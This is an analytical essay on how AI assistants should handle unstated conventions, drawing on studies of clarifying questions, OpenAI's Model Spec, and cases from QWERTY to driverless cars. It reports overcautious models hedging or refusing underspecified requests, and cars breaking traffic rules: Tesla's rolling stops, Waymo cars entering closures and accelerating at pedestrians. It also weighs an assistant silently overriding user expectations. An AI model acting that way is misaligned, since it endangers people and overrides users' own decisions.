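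Writing down every such preference has a drawback, because the models met each requirement less reliably as the prompt listed more of them. Providers also give users little warning, since they publish release notes but rarely explain which behaviors have changed, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026).

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, some users found that their usual ways of prompting no longer worked as well. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied the online protest that followed and found that about 13% of 1,482 posts described practical dependence on GPT-4o, whose quirks users had learned and built their work around.

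People who protest are not typical users, so that percentage is weak evidence of how many others had trouble. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) covers a broader set of Reddit comments and finds only a small drop in sentiment after the change (p = 0.03). Neither study separates the difficulty of learning new habits from other possible reasons for disliking the change, such as finding GPT-5 worse or missing GPT-4o's warmth.

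### Which costs researchers have measured

An unfamiliar convention can cost people in at least five ways, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Cost | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | A developer searches for "fetch" and misses "load_customer" | Not measured for code. In the tangram game, people and GPT-5 often misunderstood each other's descriptions |
| Review time | A maintainer has to work out whether unusual error handling is deliberate | METR's maintainers recorded their review times, but its main results concern what they would accept |
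| Repair | Someone renames the function and updates the list of changes | About 26 minutes per change that passed its tests, from METR's rough estimate for all faults together |
| Lost trust | The team starts checking everything the assistant does | Hanabi players' ratings and users' complaints after updates |
| Dependence | Only the assistant can explain the filing system it invented | Posts about GPT-4o show dependence on a model's habits, but not on a system it invented |

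METR had also reported in July 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. Its later finding that maintainers reject much working code makes this slightly less surprising, but nobody knows how much of the delay came from unfamiliar conventions. To find out, an experimenter could write two versions of the same working change, one in the project's usual style and one in another consistent style. Each reviewer would see one version, and the experimenter would record how long they took and what they misunderstood.

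Dependence would take longer to measure because it builds up slowly. Suppose an assistant reorganizes a team's shared folder using its own scheme, and everyone then asks it where things are. The team loses no time while the assistant is available, but it does when an update changes how the assistant files new documents, or when the team wants to switch to another company's product and has to work out the old scheme first.

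Outside software, most of the evidence concerns users' reactions to new models. Offices rarely have a written rule for every date column or a reviewer who records why a spreadsheet was sent back, so similar problems could go unnoticed there.

### If agents maintain the code themselves

In 2025, METR raised the possibility that conventions people find easy to read would matter less if agents soon do most of the maintenance. Agents have more memorized knowledge and better short-term memory than people, type faster and cost less, so they may not need the same standards of documentation and formatting. METR considered this somewhat unlikely, because such standards seem useful in any large project. In 2026, it added that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more code.

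The argument works well for conventions that only make code easier to read. SymPy, a mathematics program, limits the first line of each commit message to 71 characters. An agent can easily read a longer line, and it could reformat the messages for people who want to read them.

It works less well for conventions that serve people other than the maintainers. Jinja's users need to know what has changed, whoever wrote the code. Project owners may also want to know more about a change when an AI system wrote it. Dang and colleagues examined 12 projects, and 11 already had written rules about AI-assisted contributions.

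There is little evidence so far on whether agents themselves work better when they know a project's conventions. With the guide from He and colleagues, the three models' success rates were 6 to 9 percentage points higher, but these differences were not statistically significant. Gloaguen and colleagues also found no significant gain from instruction files. Both experiments tested the effect of telling agents about conventions, not the effect of working in a code base that lacks them.

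Agents would still have to coordinate with each other. Different models make the same choice less often than copies of one model do, and an update can change undocumented behavior. A later agent may therefore not understand a naming scheme that an earlier one invented, unless the scheme is regular enough to work out from the code or the earlier agent left a description. The team could use a convention that no person would have chosen, as long as every agent it might add later could learn it.

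People will also sometimes have to step in, for instance when an agent can't find the cause of a failure. A useful test would have agents from several companies maintain two copies of the same program for some months. In one copy they would all follow the project's written conventions, and in the other each would choose its own. The experimenter could then compare the agents' errors and costs, and time a human developer finding a fault in each copy.

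## What should an assistant do when instructions are ambiguous or silent?

Coding agents often break a project's rules because nobody has told them what the rules are. But no instruction can cover everything, so an assistant also has to interpret what a user leaves out. The user may have thought the usual answer too obvious to mention, or may want the best result and have left the details to the assistant.

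### The case for the usual option

The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperative in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Speakers try to tell listeners as much as they need to know and no more, and listeners interpret what they hear on that assumption. In one of Grice's examples, a man beside a stalled car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say whether the garage is open, but the driver can assume it is, because directing him to a closed garage would be no help.

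Grice thought practical help works the same way. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

A user who asks for a spreadsheet without mentioning the date format may be relying on this kind of inference. Colleagues already know the team's format, so the user doesn't need to mention it, but a cooperative user would say if they wanted a different one. The omission is therefore evidence that the user expects the team's usual format.

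*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares instructions for AI systems to contracts. People can't foresee every situation when they write a contract, and spelling out even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. Contracts work anyway because courts and shared norms fill the gaps. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and there is a vase in its path. If breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward, the robot has no reason to go around it. A human worker with the same instructions would go around it, knowing that employers expect their staff not to break things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need a similar ability to use norms that their instructions leave out.

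Courts don't always fill a gap with the usual term, though. Under the US Uniform Commercial Code, a court can supply a reasonable price if a sales contract omits one, but it generally won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity. *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (Ayres and Gertner, 1989) discusses this difference. A court can find out the market price, but the buyer and seller can state the quantity much more easily than a court can guess it, so the law gives them a reason to state it. Similarly, an assistant can find the date format in a team's earlier files, but it may have to ask which projects belong in the spreadsheet.

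### The case for the best result

People often delegate a task because someone else can do it better. A client who hires an architect to extend a kitchen leaves out most of the details because they trust the architect's judgment, and they would be disappointed to get only what they had pictured. An assistant that always chose the usual option would waste much of what it knows.

The argument for an assistant choosing its own solution is strongest when the result doesn't have to match other work. Suppose a user who always makes pie charts asks for a chart of sales by region. A bar chart would make the differences easier to see, and the user can read it without learning anything new. But if the chart has to go beside 11 others in an annual report, one that matches them may be better for the user, because a mismatched chart could make the whole report worse even if it is clearer on its own.

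The argument also applies when the user hasn't thought about the choice. Grice's reasoning assumes that a person who wanted something unusual would have said so, and many people wouldn't think to. For example, suppose 60% of a team's members would want the team's date format in a new spreadsheet and 40% would prefer the international one. Those who want the team's format mention it 5% of the time. If those who want the international format mention it 80% of the time, a request that leaves out the format raises the chance that the user wants the team's format to

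(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 88%.

If users who want the international format also mention it only 5% of the time, the omission isn't evidence either way and the chance stays at 60%. An assistant therefore has to judge how carefully the user chose their words.

Milli and Dragan (2019) studied what happens when a robot gets this wrong, in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* Their robot works out what a person wants from the person's behavior. A "pedagogic" person acts in a way that is meant to inform the robot, while a "literal" person doesn't consider how the robot will interpret their actions. The robot has to assume that it is dealing with one or the other. Since both want the same outcome, Milli and Dragan can prove how the four combinations rank, from best to worst:

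1. The person is pedagogic, and the robot assumes so.
2. The person is pedagogic, but the robot assumes they are literal.
3. The person is literal, and the robot assumes so.
4. The person is literal, but the robot assumes they are pedagogic.

Some of these combinations can tie. The first is at least as good as the second because the robot responds in the best way to a pedagogic person. The second is at least as good as the third because the pedagogic person behaves in the best way for a robot that assumes people are literal. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the robot responds in the best way to a literal person.

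A robot that assumes people are literal therefore avoids the worst combination, whether or not they are. Experiments with human data supported this result and showed that the pedagogic assumption is sensitive to how people actually behave.

The proof concerns what people do, so it applies to what they leave out only by analogy. It still suggests that an assistant should be careful about treating every omission as a deliberate hint. If the assistant can't tell whether the user considered the date format, 60% is a safer estimate than 88%.

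### Comparing the possible responses

A simple model can show when the assistant should follow the convention, depart from it or ask. It is only an illustration, and its values are on an arbitrary scale. Let

- *p* be the chance that the user expects the convention (otherwise they expect the better option);
- *g* be the gain from the better option;
- *m* be the cost of a mismatch between what the user expects and what they get;
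- *c* be the cost of asking.

Following the convention causes a mismatch only if the user expected the better option, so it is worth −(1 − *p*)*m* on average. Departing silently brings the gain but causes a mismatch if the user expected the convention, so it is worth *g* − *pm*. Asking is worth *g* − *c* if the user then accepts the better option. Departing silently is better than following the convention only if

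*g* > (2*p* − 1)*m*.

In each of these three cases, a mismatch costs 10:

| Case | *p* | *g* | *c* | Follow the convention | Depart silently | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful improvement, user available | 0.9 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −6 | **2** |
| Slight improvement, user busy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 | **−1** | −8.5 | −1.5 |
| No clear convention, user hard to reach | 0.5 | 3 | 8 | −5 | **−2** | −5 |

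In the first case, the better option is enough of an improvement to justify asking the user about it, but not to justify adopting it without asking. In the second, the improvement is too small to justify interrupting the user. In the third, the user is no more likely to expect the convention than the alternative, so the assistant may as well choose the better one.

The estimate of *p* can decide whether departing silently is better than following the convention. With *g* at 3 and *m* at 10, departing is better only if *p* is below 65%. In the earlier example, an assistant that learned nothing from the user's omission would put *p* at 60% and depart, while one that treated the omission as deliberate would put it at 88% and follow the convention. But if asking a question reduces the value of the result by only 1, asking is worth 2 either way, so the assistant doesn't need to know how carefully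 the user chose their words.

The user may decline the better option. If they accept it with probability *a*, and asking prevents a mismatch either way, asking is worth *ag* − *c*. In the first case, asking is still slightly better than following the convention when *a* is only 10% (−0.7 against −1), because the question also helps the few users who didn't want the convention. Asking also helps when the assistant overestimates *g*, which could lead it to depart from the convention silently. If it asks first, the user can decline.

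An assistant can also act and say what it assumed. Suppose a short note costs 0.1 and lets the user correct a mismatch early, which reduces its cost from 10 to 2:

| Case | Follow the convention with a note | Depart with a note | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful improvement, user available | −0.3 | 1.1 | **2** |
| Slight improvement, user busy | **−0.3** | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| No clear convention, user hard to reach | −1.1 | **1.9** | −5 |

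With these values, a note is always better than silence, but it doesn't change which of the three responses is best. A note helps only if the user reads it in time. A note that the assistant has deleted some files or paid a bill can come too late to reduce *m*.

Real tasks usually have many gaps, and a user who would happily answer one question may not want to answer 20. The improvement from asking instead of following the convention is *g* + (1 − *p*)*m* − *c*, so the assistant should ask first about points where the better option would help a lot or where a wrong guess is likely and harmful. It can settle most of the others from context and list the important assumptions together.

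### How well do language models guess?

An assistant needs to ask fewer questions if it can guess what users leave out. *What Prompts Don't Say* tested this on explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. The researchers drew up 20 plausible requirements for each task, such as starting with a summary or warning travelers about the weather. They wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements and checked how often GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 met the rest.

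Models met a requirement 22.6% less often on average when it was left out of the instructions. But in 41.1% of cases, they met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time, which the researchers counted as guessing it.

| Kind of requirement | Share guessed when unstated |
|---|---|
| All requirements | 41.1% |
| Requirements about format | 70.7% |
| Requirements that apply only in some situations | 22.9% |

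The researchers suggest that models do well on format because many formatting preferences are nearly universal and developers have already trained models to follow them. Conditional requirements are harder because the usual response can miss details that matter only in unusual cases. For example, someone who asks for an itinerary for a week in China in July may not think about visas or the summer weather, and a typical itinerary can easily leave both out.

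A guess that works under one prompt may fail under another. How often assistants met unstated requirements varied more than twice as much between prompts as how often they met stated ones.

Stating every requirement is unreliable because models follow requirements less consistently when given many at once. Models met a single requirement 98.7% of the time, but when given 19 together, GPT-4o met an average of 85.0% and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. The researchers then used a program to search for the best set of requirements to state, which improved Llama's performance by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The program left out 77% of the formatting requirements, compared with about 53% of requirements overall. Leaving out obvious requirements can therefore help with a model, as it does with people, if the writer knows which requirements that model will meet without being told.

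These results cannot show how well models guess what a particular user wants. No real users took part. A language model proposed many of the requirements, and the researchers kept any that at least one of three annotators considered important. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably guess better.

### Do models ask when they should?

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether coding agents ask for information they need. They started with 500 real reports of software problems that people had judged to be clear enough to work from. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a vague summary, removing details such as error messages and code. Agents attempted the tasks under three conditions:

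- with the full report;
- with the summary and no chance to ask;
- with the summary and an instruction to question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the full report.

Asking significantly improved the results of all six models, by as much as 74%, but it did not fully make up for the missing details. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, solving 89% as many tasks as it had with the full reports. DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 54%.

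Those agents had to ask. In a second experiment, the researchers gave each agent either a full report or a summary and let it decide. A neutral instruction said that it could ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one said that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often agents asked about full reports, where they didn't need to, and how often they failed to ask about summaries:

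| Model | Needless questions, neutral | Missed questions, neutral | Needless questions, strong | Missed questions, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The stronger instruction made Llama ask about almost everything, whether it needed to or not, while DeepSeek asked less and Qwen never asked. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds, asking needlessly and failing to ask when it should. Telling an assistant to ask more therefore doesn't reliably get it to ask at the right time. All six models are from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may be out of date.

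The models also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find there. When required to ask, Qwen began immediately. It averaged six questions per task, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4, but obtained only slightly more information. Some of its questions were about details it could have found in the code. Even when the simulated user told Qwen which files to change, it often searched for them again. DeepSeek's questions about the code were often too specific for the user to answer.

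A real user might be less patient than the simulated one, and the summaries were vaguer than most unclear reports people write, which tend to include more technical details. More importantly, the agents mostly lacked facts about a fault, such as an error message, which no convention can supply. These tasks therefore make asking look more useful than it would be for a date format or a function name. An assistant can often settle those by looking at earlier files, as the Claude models did with the code.

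Newer research tries to make questions more worthwhile. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks, then uses the results to train a model to ask better questions. This resembles the model above, which ranks questions by their expected benefit. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (2026) proposes that coding agents clarify requirements "just-in-time", while they work.

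Models don't always guess or ask when a request leaves something out. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes earlier research in which they hedged or refused instead. It also mentions a study in which a system improved answers by rewriting users' instructions to fill in what was missing. If the user can see and edit the rewritten version, the system has stated its assumptions before starting work; otherwise, it is still guessing silently.

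### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to assume that a user's goals resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. If the user's intent is unclear, the model should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. When it can take actions, it should be more careful about anything it can't undo. For example, if a user asks it to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters, it can suggest archiving the emails instead and show the user the newsletters before unsubscribing.

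In another example, a user asks for a business trip to London, with flights, a hotel and ground transport. Before booking anything, the assistant combines its questions into one by sending a short plan that includes its assumptions, such as nonstop flights and a $4,000 limit, and asking the user to correct or approve it. OpenAI warns that asking for confirmation too often can teach users to approve everything without reading. A trivial question can therefore make users less likely to read the next important one.

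The 2025 version also explains why OpenAI wrote down default behavior. A request for code, for instance, may or may not call for a detailed explanation. Having a model work this out from general principles each time would be impractical and would make its behavior harder to predict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes defaults as a "best guess" that lets people know what to expect without writing their own instructions.

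A written default can become a convention between a model and its users. Once users know that the model normally gives a short explanation with its code, they don't have to mention explanations in their requests, and the model can treat the omission as evidence that they are satisfied with the default. Most users will never read the Spec and will learn what to expect from experience, so even a well-written default is of little use if the model doesn't follow it consistently.

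OpenAI dropped most of the detailed style guidance from the October 2026 version of its Model Spec and instead tells models to adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Stronger defaults remain for matters such as objectivity. A user can ask the model to argue for a particular view, but the model should not adopt one because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

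This division is consistent with the *p*, *g*, *m* and *c* model. A wrong guess about style usually does little harm because users can see and correct it. A wrong guess is riskier when it makes an answer lean towards what users already believe, because they may not notice. However, people who relied on the old defaults, such as a team whose weekly reports have always come in the same form, will find style harder to predict.

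The new version has a section on using context, which includes memories and earlier conversations. Cornelißen describes several of its rules:

- A model should not use information merely because it is available.
- A request made in one situation is not a lasting preference unless the user says so.
- The model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred.
- Inferred preferences never override explicit instructions from the same source or a higher authority.

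If a user once asked for YYYY-MM-DD dates in a file for a foreign client, the model should not assume they want that format in the team's next spreadsheet. The model should also consider the audience. In one of the Spec's examples, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues.

OpenAI has also added a default that models should follow relevant social norms. According to Newsroom America, following social and professional norms is, in the Spec, part of acting with care towards the people affected. This default is close to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's view that norms should fill gaps in instructions. The model must still decide which norms are relevant, which can be difficult when a user's colleagues and clients follow different ones.

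### Suggesting a better option without imposing it

The Spec addresses the argument for pursuing the best result by warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. A model may consider how the user would react to new information or more time to think. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of someone about to send an angry email. The model can point out that they might regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

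According to Mowshowitz, the Spec also includes an instruction for the assistant to check with the user about new opportunities they might want. An assistant that has thought of a better date format or a clearer chart should therefore usually mention it. Being 95% sure that the user would accept the change is not the same as having their agreement. The *p*, *g*, *m* and *c* model does not include the value of letting people make their own decisions, so it can favor departing silently where the Spec would not. In the model's third case, where asking is too burdensome, an assistant following the Spec could still make an easily reversible change and clearly tell the user about it.

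If a request is ambiguous, the assistant should cover every reading when it can. For instance, a user who asks for "last year's figures" in October may mean the previous calendar year or the financial year that ended in June. The assistant can put both in a table with clear labels. If a form has room for only one number, the assistant has to ask which one the user wants or state which one it chose.

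Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. This arguably applies to the example of the agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details change. Almost any reasonable rule would lead the agent to ask, because a wrong payment could be large and hard to recover, changed details are a common sign of fraud, and answering takes the user a few seconds.

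A more useful example would make these considerations conflict. Suppose an assistant is writing a report that the user will present at 8 a.m. Earlier reports were 12 pages long, but the assistant thinks two pages would suit the audience much better. The user is asleep and won't have time to rewrite the report in the morning. The assistant could write the usual 12 pages and put a short version in a separate file, so that the user can choose. But if it has time to do only one well, it has to choose between the usual format and the one it thinks is better. Telling it to be faithful to the user's intent doesn't settle which to write, because the user may never have considered a shorter report.

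Mowshowitz also notes that users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which nobody could override in 2025. For example, a user could presumably tell an agent to stop reporting routine changes. This gives people more control over how often the agent interrupts them, but someone who turns off these reports loses a chance to notice when the agent has guessed wrong.

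In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, using 596 prompts based on the version in force that March. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers. The prompts cover the whole Spec, so the scores don't show how well the models handle unclear requests in particular. The prompts are also simple text conversations, in which the user can immediately correct a wrong guess. Guo and Wolfe didn't test agents that act on their own, leaving those to OpenAI's internal tests.

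## When should an assistant depart from a convention, and whose convention counts?

An assistant that usually follows conventions will sometimes follow bad ones. A convention can waste people's time, lead them to break the law, or keep them from a better method that an AI system has found. An assistant may also face several conventions at once, since the user, the team, the profession and the country can each have their own.

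### When a convention is inefficient

Economists' best-known example is the keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argues that typists ended up with the wrong layout because of accidents in the early history of the typewriter. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error so that the metal arms carrying the letters would jam less often. Later machines avoided jams in other ways. Some sold well with a layout whose middle row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. But between 1895 and 1905, their makers began to offer QWERTY too.

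David's explanation is that offices want machines that typists already know how to use, and typists want to learn the layout that most offices have, so each new user makes a layout more attractive to the next. Retraining a typist also costs much more than building a machine with different keys.

He compares this to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose the urn starts with one red ball and one blue one, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same color. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In this simple version, the mix of colors can settle at any proportion. If being common gives a color a large enough advantage, one color eventually takes over almost the whole urn, and the first few draws strongly influence which one.

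This explains how people could get stuck with a bad layout, but QWERTY is an example only if a better layout exists. David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which had found that retraining typists on August Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in Reason, describes what they learned when they tracked down the Navy's report.

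The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's layout, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a 75% gain. Another 18 typists received more training on QWERTY and improved by only 28%. But the Navy calculated the Dvorak group's gain from the first and last test scores, and the QWERTY group's from averages of the first four and last four tests. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. According to a later researcher, Dvorak ran the experiment himself, and he owned the patent.

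A government-commissioned test in the 1950s had the opposite result. Ten typists trained on the new layout for four hours a day and needed more than 25 days to regain their old speed. They then continued training alongside ten equally skilled QWERTY typists, who improved faster.

Liebowitz and Margolis were defending markets against government intervention, and their article is openly polemical. Still, the remaining evidence for Dvorak is modest. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced typists type common letter pairs on both layouts and found Dvorak 4% faster. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* explains that people can remain stuck with an inferior technology unless the future gain from a new one outweighs the burden of switching. A typist who spent 100 hours retraining and then typed 4% faster would need about 2,500 hours of typing to make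 up the time.

It is also unclear how often people get stuck with an inferior convention. David wrote that his story alone could not show this. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 experiment in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for participants who stayed with an inferior product and found none.

Like Dvorak, an assistant that has thought of a better date format is judging its own proposal. It can easily list the benefits of YYYY-MM-DD, but it will find it harder to see how much time colleagues would spend converting files, repairing import scripts and correcting each other's habits. An inefficient convention is a good reason to suggest a change, but the assistant should account for that time first.

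### How Sweden changed sides of the road

Some improvements are worthless unless everyone adopts them together. Until 1967, Swedes drove on the left, although all the neighboring countries drove on the right and more than 90% of Swedish drivers had cars with the steering wheel on the left. Sitting on the left gave these drivers a poor view of oncoming traffic, which made overtaking on narrow roads dangerous. But in a 1955 referendum, 83% voted to keep driving on the left.

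Parliament approved the change anyway in 1963, and the country spent four years preparing. Workers put up new signs and traffic signals and kept them covered until the day of the change. On September 3, 1967, the authorities kept nonessential traffic off the roads from 1 a.m. to 6 a.m. Anyone still driving had to stop at 4:50, move carefully to the right-hand side, and wait there until 5:00.

The switch went smoothly. Swedes reported 125 traffic accidents on the following Monday, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays. According to Popular Science, Sweden had 1,077 road deaths in 1967, down from 1,313 in 1965, and 57% of Swedes viewed the change favorably afterwards. Lower speed limits and unusually cautious driving probably explain some of the improvement, and accident rates were back to their old level by 1969. The figures therefore suggest that a country can change a convention safely,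 but they are weaker evidence that driving on the right is safer.

A Swede persuaded in 1966 by the arguments for driving on the right couldn't switch alone, because that would have caused a crash. They could campaign for the change, just as an assistant can suggest a new date format. The assistant can also do much of the preparation by listing the files that need converting, testing the scripts that read them and proposing a day for the switch.

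The decision to change a convention belongs to someone other than the assistant. Sweden's parliament had the authority to overrule the referendum, and voters could remove its members. A manager may have similar authority over a team's files, but an assistant doesn't gain that authority by being right about which date format is better.

### When common practice is unlawful or unsafe

Many drivers slow down at a stop sign without fully stopping. In October 2020, Tesla introduced a "rolling stop" feature that let some of its cars do the same. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes how the feature worked. A car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the driver had turned the feature on, visibility was good, every road at the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car detected no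 relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there were "no safety issues", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). After two meetings with the regulator, the company recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with a software update.

Rolling stops are common, but they are not a convention in Lewis's sense. A driver who stops fully while others roll through loses a few seconds, and usually nobody else is worse off. The rule that cars stop is much closer to a convention, because pedestrians and other drivers rely on it when they decide whether to go. An office may have habits like the rolling stop, such as emailing customer records without encryption because everyone always has. Joining in wouldn't help anyone coordinate, so the assistant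 should decline and explain why.

Driverless taxis raise harder cases. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo has tried to make its taxis "confidently assertive" because overly passive ones disrupt traffic. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at the company, gave an example in which two rules conflict. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic. A person stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would cross the line to pass it, and Waymo's cars now do too. Since the car can't obey both rules, following local practice seems reasonable.

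The argument is weaker when only one side benefits from the practice. SFist (2025) describes Waymos that start rolling when a pedestrian has nearly cleared the crosswalk, as impatient human drivers do, even though this is technically against the rules. One pedestrian told Bindley that he was "taken off guard" when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. Drivers behind the car may be pleased, but the pedestrian was relying on the official rule.

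Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over more than 270 million miles through June 2026. These are the company's own figures, and they cover both cautious and assertive driving, so we can't tell from them whether the change of style helped.

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026. Three of the company's cars had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo later recalled its cars for a software update. According to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the recall covered closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic. At such an intersection, a driver has to ignore the posted rules and follow whoever is directing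 traffic.

A car can also break local rules without imitating local drivers. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Belgian road-safety group's test of Tesla's driver-assistance software. The software averaged 44 km/h in 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested and repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it. It displayed the wrong speed limit in 90% of the zones, so it probably failed to recognize the rules rather than learning from Belgian drivers to ignore them.

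### When AI finds a better move

The board game Go offers the best evidence that people can gain from an AI system's unconventional choices. Professional players had long relied on inherited opening patterns when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to rate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, comparing each with the program's own choice.

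Professionals made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these became associated with better play. The timing suggests AI was responsible, although an analysis of past games can't prove it. Some of the improvement may come from players memorizing what the programs do.

If Go players had kept an AI system to their traditional openings, they would have learned much less from it. But Go is competitive, and a strong move doesn't need the opponent's cooperation. Let *V*(*a*, *b*) be a player's result after move *a* and reply *b*. The move guarantees the player at least

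min_b *V*(*a*, *b*),

the result after the best reply the opponent has. An opponent who doesn't understand the move may choose a worse reply, which can only help. In the date-format game, both players earn 0 whenever they choose differently, so even the better format guarantees nothing. A clever hint in Hanabi is similarly worthless if the partner takes it as a signal to discard the card.

New ideas also spread more easily in Go. A player who learns a better opening can use it in the next game, but a team member who learns a better date format has to persuade the team first.

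Many tasks call for convention in some parts and leave the assistant free to choose its own solution in others. When an assistant writes a function that sorts customer records, it can use a faster method that nobody on the team has seen, provided the function returns the same results. But it should follow convention for the function's name and return format, because other people's code depends on them. It should also explain an unusual method briefly, since somebody may have to repair the function later.

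### Whose convention should the assistant follow?

Suppose a user in London writes dates as MM/DD/YYYY out of habit, the team uses DD/MM/YYYY, and the team's software engineers use YYYY-MM-DD. To choose a format, the assistant can start by identifying who will have to use the result and following the convention of the smallest group that includes all of them.

| Document | Who has to use the dates | What to write |
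|---|---|---|
| Private notes | The user | The user's own format |
| Project deadlines | The team | The team's format |
| An official form | A government office | The format that the form requires |
| A report for clients in several countries | People with different habits | YYYY-MM-DD, or the month as a word |

A small group's own files are also much better evidence than the habits of a whole country. Suppose that 5% of teams in a country prefer YYYY-MM-DD and write 95% of their files that way, while the other 95% use it in only 5% of their files. Before seeing any files, the assistant should put the chance that a team prefers YYYY-MM-DD at 5%. After one file in that format, the chance is

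(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 50%,

and after a second it is 95%. This assumes that the files are independent. If one person copied the second from the first, it adds very little.

An explicit instruction normally takes priority over these guesses. If a user who is entitled to choose the format asks for MM/DD/YYYY in the team's spreadsheet, the assistant should use it and mention that the other files differ. If the assistant has only seen the user write dates that way in private notes, it should usually keep the team's format in a shared file.

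An assistant should sometimes follow the profession's rule over the team's. US hospital accreditation rules tell staff to write "units" in full on medication orders, because a handwritten "U" can look like a zero and turn 10 units into 100. Even if everyone on a ward writes "U", an assistant preparing an order should write "units". The patient bears the risk and has no say in the ward's habits, and colleagues will understand the full word. Similarly, an assistant should follow the law on handling customer records even if its office habitually doesn't.

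The wider culture's conventions are most useful when the assistant knows nothing more specific about the case. It may know only that a person is writing from India, or not even that. In practice, it then defaults to whatever its training made most likely.

### Whose culture is the default?

That default resembles some cultures more than others. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, gave five OpenAI models ten questions from international surveys of values. Without further instructions, all five gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the models to answer like someone from a particular country, the newer models moved closer to the survey results for 71% to 81% of countries and territories, but not for the rest.

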